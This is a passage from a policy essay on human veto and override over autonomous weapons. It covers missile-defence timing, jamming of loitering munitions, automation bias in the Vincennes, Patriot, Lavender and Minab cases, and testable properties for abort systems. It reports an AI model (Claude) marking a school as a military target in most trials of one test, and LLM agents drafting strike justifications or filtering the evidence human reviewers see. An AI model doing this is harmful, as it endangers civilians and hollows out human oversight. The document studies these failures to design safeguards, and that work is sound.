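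with both heights in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly around the Earth. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres.

Cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement are thought to fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or roughly 300 metres a second (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*). A missile at that speed covers 28 kilometres in 92 seconds, and a supersonic missile at 900 metres a second covers the same distance in 31 seconds.

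The ship's equipment uses up part of this time. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that many short-range systems in automatic mode take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The interceptor then has to reach the target. The Sea Sparrow, an older ship-launched interceptor, works best between 1.5 and 6.5 kilometres from the ship and takes 6 to 25 seconds to get there, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). If it misses, the Phalanx gun opens fire at about 3.6 kilometres (NavWeaps, *Description for Phalanx*).

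The table combines these figures, counting from the moment the missile crosses the horizon.

| Event | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system is ready to fire | 6 s | 6 s |
| Launch for an intercept 6.5 km from the ship | 45 s | Already too late |
| Last launch for an intercept 1.5 km from the ship | 81 s | 23 s |
| Phalanx opens fire at 3.6 km | 80 s | 27 s |
| Missile hits the ship | 92 s | 31 s |

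Against the slower missile, the interceptor has to wait until 45 seconds have passed, because the target is beyond its best range before then. This gives an officer about 39 seconds to examine the contact and refuse permission without weakening the defence. After that, each second of delay brings the intercept closer to the ship and reduces the chance of a second shot.

The supersonic missile leaves no such free time. An interceptor launched after six seconds meets it about 5 kilometres out. If an officer thinks for five seconds first, the interceptor meets it about 4 kilometres out. The officer has 17 seconds at most before the last useful launch, and if the interceptor misses, there is no time to launch another. A person can say yes or no in 17 seconds, but can do little more than confirm what the screen shows.

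These figures overstate the time the officer has. Waves can hide a small missile from the radar for a while, and sailors need time to report what they see to someone with the authority to decide. But *Meaning-less Human Control* probably overstates the problem when it asks how anyone could deliberate within six seconds. Six seconds is how quickly the machine can fire, which may be much sooner than it has to.

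Better sensors also give the crew more time. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the same missile. If the radar is powerful enough to detect the missile at that range, the ship's crew gets 13 minutes of warning against the slower missile and more than four against the faster one. Few ships can count on having such an aircraft overhead all the time.

Crews in the Red Sea have worked within similar limits. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes Jeremy Robertson, commander of the American destroyer, as saying that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time the crew checked whether the missile was heading for them and within reach, and made sure nobody was on deck. The horizon calculation does not apply to these missiles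 because they descend from high altitude. People took part in these decisions, though Robertson also said he needed complete confidence in his watch teams and their systems.

In January 2024 another destroyer, USS Gravely, had less time. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that earlier Houthi missiles had been destroyed eight miles or more from American ships. The missile approaching Gravely got within about a mile, some five seconds from impact, before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. A senior defence official declined to explain why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). At 300 metres a second, the missile would have taken about seven seconds to fly from the range at which Phalanx opens fire to the point where it was destroyed. Asking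 an officer for approval at that stage could have taken all seven seconds.

### Control over the mode instead of the shot

An officer who has no time to judge each missile can still decide beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself. This veto over automatic mode remains possible because its timing does not depend on the missile's speed. The officer can check civilian flight schedules and the positions of friendly aircraft before switching on automatic mode, and can switch it off when the danger has passed or an airliner is due.

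The crew can also adjust what the automatic mode does. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Phalanx checks whether an object on its radar is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed lies within a set range. The crew can change the speed limits by hand. Operators of air defence systems also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which define zones where it is safe to fire. An American military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to people entering doctrine into a ship's combat system to select its automated reactions to threats.

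However, a decision about the mode applies to a whole category of objects. If an airliner strays from its planned route, the settings may not protect it, and someone has to notice the error and stop the gun. Many longer-range systems send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, but SIPRI notes that this is uncommon on close-in guns.

The main defensive systems divide the work as follows.

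| System | What the machine can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Search, track, fire, check the result and cease fire | Whether to use automatic mode; in manual mode, a sailor fires after the system recommends it |
| Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers | Detect and track threats, and engage them in full automatic mode | Which automated reactions to allow |
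| Patriot, a ground-based missile system | Classify targets, and launch in automatic mode | Whether to authorise a launch in semi-automatic mode, or halt one in automatic mode |
| Iron Dome, an Israeli system against rockets | Predict where a rocket will land and whether to intercept it | Which mode suits the threat |

The US Navy built its close-in weapons for responses that "exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). SIPRI assumes that such guns normally run in automatic mode under supervision because they are the last line of defence. On Aegis ships, crews reserve full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. For Patriot and Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on the type of threat and how close it is.

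The Patriot missile system offers the best evidence of the drawbacks of an approval gate. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators can abort an interceptor in flight, so launching it does not end human control. But in automatic mode, they have few points at which they can influence an engagement. Hawley considers ballistic missile defence too complex and too fast for a person to take a direct part in each step.

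After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, the US Air Force let them fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley says getting this often takes too long to stop short-range ballistic missiles, so the decision in effect made Patriot unusable against them. No more ballistic missiles came, so the army never learned how many would have got through. After the first accident, Patriot crews had tried a less restrictive arrangement, leaving the software in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This in effect required a person to approve each group of shots, but a misunderstanding about the arrangement contributed to the second accident.

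Active protection systems on armoured vehicles leave even less time. They detect an incoming anti-tank missile or rocket and fire at it a moment before it hits. According to SIPRI, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. Nobody can approve or supervise an engagement that short, but the crew can switch the system off. When mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, the Israeli Trophy system reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with the operator.

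Singapore is therefore right that a person cannot meaningfully intervene in some defensive engagements. That is a strong argument against requiring approval for every shot, but not against requiring people to control when the system may fire by itself. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took a similar position in 2020. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, the campaign thought Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control because they operate within tight parameters, target munitions and allow a human override. The study disagrees, because a person with only a few seconds to override the system may be unable to do so in practice.

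### Jamming and guidance in the last few hundred metres

The operator of a loitering munition usually has enough time to intervene. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can circle while its operator studies a lorry, and it covers about 800 metres during a 30-second pause. The greater difficulty is keeping the operator in contact with the munition.

A radio-controlled drone sends video to its operator and receives commands in return. A jammer drowns out one of these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times as strong as the commands. The link therefore tends to fail close to the target, where the defenders have their jammers. The drone also descends for the attack,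 and hills or buildings can then block the signal even without jamming.

Drone makers supplying both sides in Ukraine responded by adding terminal guidance. The operator marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software then steers the drone towards that image. If the drone locks on from 500 metres away and immediately loses contact, it flies by itself for about 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A person still approves the target, but nobody can abort the attack during those seconds if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

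These drones fall outside both the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons and the scope that the GGE's chair recorded, because a person has picked the target. An abort requirement in an instrument with that scope would not apply to the main form of autonomy that jamming has encouraged.

Most figures on how well terminal guidance works come from people who make or buy it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that terminal guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. She estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Ukraine acquired nearly two million drones that year, so only about one in 200 had such software. The share has probably risen since. The drone software company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by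 the end of the year, but this does not show how many attacks used the software.

The Russian V2U selects its own targets, according to Ukraine's military intelligence agency. Examining the hardware can establish that a munition carries a camera and a computer capable of recognising images, but not how often the software, rather than a person, chose what to attack.

Both armies have also responded to jamming with drones that unspool a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. The operator can watch the target and turn the drone away until impact. The fibre adds weight, restricts the range and can snag or break, so it does not suit a munition that seeks out radars hundreds of kilometres away. At the shorter distances of most front-line attacks, though, an army that accepts these drawbacks can often keep the ability to abort despite jamming.

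In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational argument for autonomy. But it adds that unintended attacks and escalation are also most likely when communications are lost, because nobody can recall the weapon. Armies can reduce this danger by requiring the weapon to stop when it loses contact. China's delegate told the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when this happens, according to the UN transcript.

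### One operator and many weapons

Even with a good link, one person can follow only a few attacks at once. In the ship example, an officer had 39 seconds to check a subsonic missile. If each check takes eight seconds, the officer can check at most four missiles that appear together.

A warship can divide the work among more people. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that 10 to 20 sailors keep watch in an American warship's combat information centre. A former destroyer commander told him that checking and rechecking the identity of even a couple of aircraft is hard, that doing so for 15 is "really hard", and that missiles and drones make it harder still. Extra staff also have to coordinate, including across ships. Several ships share one picture of the sky, and one of them can impose its identification of an object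 on the others even if somebody disagrees.

The fastest objects are often the easiest to identify. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen at high speed leaves little doubt about what it is, whereas drones behave like aeroplanes, which may be friendly or hostile. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes about nine minutes to cover the 28 kilometres that the supersonic missile covers in half a minute. A crew could let the system engage fast missiles automatically and reserve its attention and power of approval for slower, more doubtful contacts. This works less well when fast missiles and slower contacts arrive together.

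The number of target-seeking munitions one operator can supervise depends on how often each needs a decision. Suppose each munition's software flags a vehicle about twice in half an hour, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. Each munition then takes one minute of the operator's time per half hour, so one person could in theory supervise 30. But if ten munitions find the same convoy and each flags a lorry within a minute, the operator has five minutes of checking to do.

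This overload only delays the attacks if there is an approval gate, and some lorries get away. But if the operator can only abort, the munitions attack while the operator is still checking the first few. One person can therefore safely supervise fewer weapons with an abort than with an approval gate, unless the attacks are spread out. A treaty could let states choose the number but require them to test it under the busiest conditions they expect, since an average would not show the overload.

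Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, make individual approval harder still. SIPRI found that military planners tended to prefer decentralised control, in which the operator gives the swarm a task and the drones divide it among themselves. The swarm can then survive the loss of individual drones and needs less radio capacity. Several people could share supervision, with one of them approving high-risk actions. A person could also veto the whole swarm's attack, but stopping one drone that has picked the wrong lorry would require an interface that singles it out in time. Hepworth and colleagues see the rising number of robots per person as a reason to replace control with command, but armies could also launch fewer weapons at once.

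### Where a veto is impossible and where it is only costly

The next table separates approval of each attack from the power to abort one that has begun.

| Use | Approve each attack | Abort an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Active protection on a tank | Impossible | Impossible |
| Close-in gun against missiles | Impractical | Possible for a few seconds |
| Longer-range defence against missiles | Possible against a few subsonic missiles, doubtful against fast ones or a large salvo | Possible if the interceptor accepts commands, as Patriot's does |
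| Munition with a working link | Possible, but takes time and staff | Possible |
| Munition with terminal guidance, under jamming | Possible before lock-on | Lost with the radio link |
| Munition that searches beyond the reach of any link | Impossible | Impossible |

The first and last rows look alike, but for different reasons. A tank crew cannot slow down the rocket coming towards it. An army that sends a munition out of contact has chosen to do so, and could instead limit it to targets approved before launch or keep it within range of a relay. The army would then be unable to attack some targets and might lose some battles. That is a serious disadvantage, but states accept disadvantages of this kind whenever they agree to restrict a useful weapon.

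Stationary guns, at the other extreme, can leave an operator much more time to intervene. South Korea's Super aEgis II can detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight, according to SIPRI, and walking that distance takes more than half an hour. The manufacturer designed the gun to engage targets by itself, but added safeguards after prospective customers worried about mistakes. In its strictest mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. The company said all its customers used this mode.

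ARI follows the same distinction in proposing that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, though commanders could waive the requirement. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* exempts active protection systems, land-based guns that shoot down rockets and shells, and other defences against incoming projectiles. The requirement would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles and other platforms where time is less critical. Five seconds would stop a weapon from firing the instant it finds a match, but would rarely be enough for a person to work out whether a lorry is carrying soldiers or refugees. A treaty could require much more time for a munition that can circle for several minutes.

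Such an exemption would have to depend on the target. Phalanx can also engage small attack boats, which have people on board. A boat travelling at 40 knots takes about three minutes to cover the 3.6 kilometres that a supersonic missile covers in four seconds. An exemption for ships' guns would remove the veto in both cases, even though an officer has time to use it against a boat.

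## Whether people use a veto when they have one

A person who has enough time and a working link to veto a mistaken attack may still let it go ahead. This has happened several times in air defence and AI-assisted targeting. Some people did so because they trusted the machine, while others misread correct data or never saw the information that would have made them object.

### How a reviewer misses a mistake

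Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a milk lorry that software has labelled an army truck. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simplified flight display. Students who had only the instruments missed about 3% of the events they should have reported. Others also had an automated aid, and they missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

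More accurate automation can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Rare mistakes are also harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

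Attention also fades during long periods of monitoring. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A reviewer who checks hundreds of mostly correct targets has much the same job, usually with less time for each decision.

Commanders can add to the pressure by setting a rate of strikes that leaves little time to object. Software allows higher rates with fewer staff, which also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the targeting platform Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

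### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings, got no reply, and fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

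The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had linked it to a military code that probably came from an aircraft on the ground. An officer warned that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The inquiry attributed the errors to stress and to the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected.

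Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The inquiry supports a weaker claim, that the data were right and people made the identification. Either way, the ship could not fire its missiles without human approval. The captain had three to four minutes between learning of the contact and deciding to fire, far longer than a crew has when a supersonic missile appears at the horizon.

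The Patriot accidents of 2003 fit the usual idea of automation bias better. On the night of 22 March, an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to a 2004 summary by Britain's Ministry of Defence, the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft electronically and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed.

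The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on identifying false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had a usable veto, and even a short delay might have saved the aircraft, but they believed it was a missile coming straight at them.

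On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system displayed the jet as a ballistic missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, with organisations that defaulted to the automated settings contributing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly concluded in 2005 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

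The board also compared the numbers of friendly and hostile objects in the sky. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms and nine correct alarms, so a crew that saw the word "missile" would have been looking at a friendly aircraft about half the time. Operators can't allow for this unless someone tells them how rare real attacks are.

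### Lavender and the 20-second review

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the best-known account of a nominal veto. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Abraham reported that the system's list contained as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak.

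According to the investigation, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, found the system about 90% accurate at identifying links to militant groups, and approved its general use. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software chose someone. An extract published by Longreads (2024) quotes an officer who said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Another officer recalled that superiors constantly demanded more targets.

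The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, that its information systems were only tools for analysts, and that analysts had to independently check whether each target met the legal definition. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack.

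Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20-second figure. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they say that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Quick reviews and a deliberate choice about risk are compatible, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate has little reason to require longer reviews. Records of how long each review took could settle the dispute, but the army does not appear to have published any.

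If the figure of 20 seconds per target is right, a reviewer who works without a break sees 180 targets an hour. If 10% of them are wrong, the reviewer should stop 18. A reviewer who catches a third of those stops 6 and lets 12 through.

The reviewer has reduced the error rate only from 10% to about 7%, since 12 of the 174 approved targets are still wrong. The table varies the assumptions for the same 180 targets. The shares of errors caught are illustrative, because nobody has published real figures.

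| Review | Wrong targets | Share caught | Wrong approvals | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | 18 | One third | 12 | 1 |
| 20 seconds each, tired reviewer | 18 | One tenth | About 16 | 1 |
| 20 seconds each by two independent reviewers | 18 | Five ninths | 8 | 2 |
| 5 minutes each | 18 | Two thirds | 6 | 15 |
| 20 seconds each, software wrong 1% of the time | 1.8 | One tenth | About 1.6 | 1 |

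In the last row, the reviewer is almost useless, but the fewest mistakes remain because the software is better. That advantage disappears if the army uses the time it saves to strike ten times as many targets. The 10% figure also understates the possible legal errors, because it covers only whether a person had links to a militant group. A strike on a real militant can still be disproportionate, and checking that a name belongs to a man doesn't prevent that. The veto may mainly make an officer in this position the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

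### What experiments have measured

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice about military targets by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants saw an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

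Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. Among those advised by an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after about 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

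Because the advice was often right, changing an answer was not always a mistake, so the 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues counted cases in which people followed wrong advice. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Comparison group |
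|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong, estimated | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to give in to wrong advice. They also paid attention to evidence of reliability, switching about twice as often when an adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still going on. Training may help, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets also did better in practice and the two surveys took place three years apart.

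Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept correct advice. The figure probably exaggerates that reluctance. The totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the number of all easier rounds in which people received AI advice, so they seem to include participants who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

A targeting officer may show more automation bias than the participants in this task did. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check it against a guide. A reviewer normally sees the machine's suggestion first and may have nothing to compare it with. The experiment also lasted ten rounds instead of a whole shift, and participants were not under pressure to find more targets. It did not measure errors of omission, which may have mattered most in Iran.

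### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other counts are higher. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

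The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls had separated it from the compound for about ten years, and satellite images showed a playground and a separate entrance. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's investigation. An intelligence analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

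Maven combined this kind of data with other intelligence and helped staff generate and rank targets. Nothing in the published accounts establishes that AI chose the school by itself, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. A Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates is also not an autonomous weapon. People approved the strike at a stage where they could have stopped it.

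Early accounts blamed human intelligence work. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials thought the compound had probably been on an American target list that went back decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, they would have had little reason to object.

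Bloomberg's September account suggests that automation bias also played a part. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the absence of a warning to mean that the target was sound, which is an error of omission. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

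The officials also said that President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and they pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

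That pace did not have to rule out careful checks. If one person spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, which about 63 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. A large military could assign that many people, and it could spread the work over the days before the attack. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) similarly holds the Pentagon responsible. She places Minab in a series with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

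The Pentagon's findings were still unpublished about nine months after the strike, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*. Until they are published, any estimate of how much each failure contributed will depend on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

### When software decides what the reviewer sees

The Minab reviewers lacked a fact that an analyst had already found. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic expects agents built on large language models to make this a general problem, because they would decide which facts reach people. Such an agent can redirect sensors, reconcile reports, break a goal into smaller tasks and decide when to ask a person for help. Davidovic argues that initiative and interpretation then move from people to software early in the targeting cycle, and that approval at the end becomes "window-dressing".

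She compares the final reviewer to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that a suspect was near the scene and owned the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi, so the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The prosecutor made the formal decision, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

A targeting agent might discard a patrol's report that aid workers had borrowed three army lorries, then tell an operator that three army lorries are parked behind a warehouse. The operator might find no reason to object, however long she studies the image. Software may also supply the reasons for a strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

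One could object that commanders have always relied on information that others selected, as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot did. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but she requires at least that human judgement be a real part of the explanation for why a target was hit. When analysts filter the evidence, their judgement is part of that explanation, even if it was poor, but when an agent filters it, the intentions of the commander and the developer may both fail to explain the result.

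Another reply is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic doubts this, because an agent makes too many small choices for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI to summarise them. Her argument is strongest for agents that discard evidence without leaving a usable record, and weaker where a reviewer can search the original reports for anything the summary left out. A human filing system can hide the decisive fact just as well, as happened at Minab, where software that searched both databases might have found the analyst's note.

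Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She proposes tougher testing, fixed rules in the software that no language model can reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the result. Her argument implies that a veto over the strike alone is not enough if the agent has already chosen the evidence.

### Remedies and their evidence

Several procedures might make reviewers more likely to stop a mistake. No published trials seem to have tested these procedures with people who approve real attacks, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies and other kinds of inspection.

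The Lieber Institute lists minimum review protocols among the safeguards the American approach needs. A minimum time would rule out approval after 20 seconds, but a reviewer could wait without checking the target. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds do not show how much extra time helps, because they changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. A list of required checks would probably help more. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. For Minab, the useful check was comparing recent and old satellite images, which no minimum time would guarantee. Reviewers could also record their own identification before seeing the software's, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did.

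Planted test cases are the remedy with the best evidence from other fields. Airport security software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. An army could put known schools and clinics into the review queue in the same way. If a reviewer stopped 10 of 30 planted cases, the true catch rate would probably be between a fifth and a half, low enough for the army to conclude that the review was failing. The software would have to reliably remove every planted case before any order reached a weapon.

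A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers can make different mistakes. In the worked example, two independent reviewers reduce the wrong approvals from 12 to 8, but the number stays at 12 if both read the same outdated record. In the Vincennes case, Commander David Carlson, whose frigate USS Sides was nearby, could have been a second reviewer. He later wrote that he had tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat. No procedure required the two ships to agree, so his judgement did not stop the attack.

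The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after Minab, Palantir built tools for the American military that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people had missed. Central Command also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to the same article. The Decoder describes a simpler idea, in which software would compare target data with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

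General-purpose models have done badly at a related task. The testing company Vals gave several of them satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, when a wall already separated the school from the compound, and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more than any other model tested. Anthropic acknowledged that the results were unacceptable. The task was simplified, and asking for targets may lead a model to name some, so the result does not measure how well a tool built to look for objections would work. It is still a good reason to let such a tool block or question a target but never clear one. Even then, reviewers may relax because they expect the tool to catch mistakes, as some reportedly did with Maven.

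Capping each reviewer's workload would address the cause of many short reviews. If each target needs five minutes, one reviewer can handle 12 an hour, so a commander who wants 180 an hour must provide 15 reviewers or accept fewer strikes. Mackworth's results also support regular breaks. A cap is easier to apply to attacks, where an army chooses how many targets to strike and how many munitions to launch at once, than to air defence, where the enemy decides how many missiles arrive.

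A reviewer who has a veto may be afraid to use it. In May 1987, 14 months before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired at the jet. The navy removed the Stark's captain from command and reprimanded him, and he retired. The navy punished nobody for shooting down flight 655, and the captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his period in command. An officer who compared the two cases could conclude that holding fire was riskier for their career than firing.

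Armies could change those incentives by requiring written reasons for approvals but not refusals, and by keeping refusals out of performance reviews. An officer defending a ship would still have to weigh the lives of the crew. But an operator who calls off a loitering munition usually risks only letting a lorry escape, so protecting her from punishment for an honest refusal would do the army much less harm.

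## What an override system would have to guarantee

An operator who decides to call off an attack depends on an override system, meaning the hardware, software, communication link and procedures that carry out her decision. A treaty could forbid anyone to bypass this system or delegate its use to a machine, but engineers cannot test a weapon against that rule until someone breaks it down into separate properties.

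In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that largely follows the proposal by Coons and Reed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Congress is still negotiating the final version. These requirements do not settle whether a program may give the command on a person's behalf or whether a later update may take the control away.

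### Eight properties and how to test them

| Property | A test for the loitering munition |
|---|---|
| The command arrives in time | Send abort commands during practice dives, with and without jamming, and count how many work |
| Only authorised people can give it | Try controls that the army has not registered; the munition should reject them all |
| The weapon cannot attack without an approval or ignore an abort | Withhold approval while the software reports a perfect match; the warhead should stay unarmed |
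| Nothing can stand in for the person | Check that each approval needs a physical action by a named person, covers one target and works once |
| Updates cannot remove it | Repeat every test after each software change |
| The person sees enough to decide | Show operators recorded cases that include civilian vehicles, and count their mistakes |
| The system records every use | Compare its log with a separate recording of the test |
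| An enemy cannot trigger it | Have a test team send false commands; the munition should ignore them |

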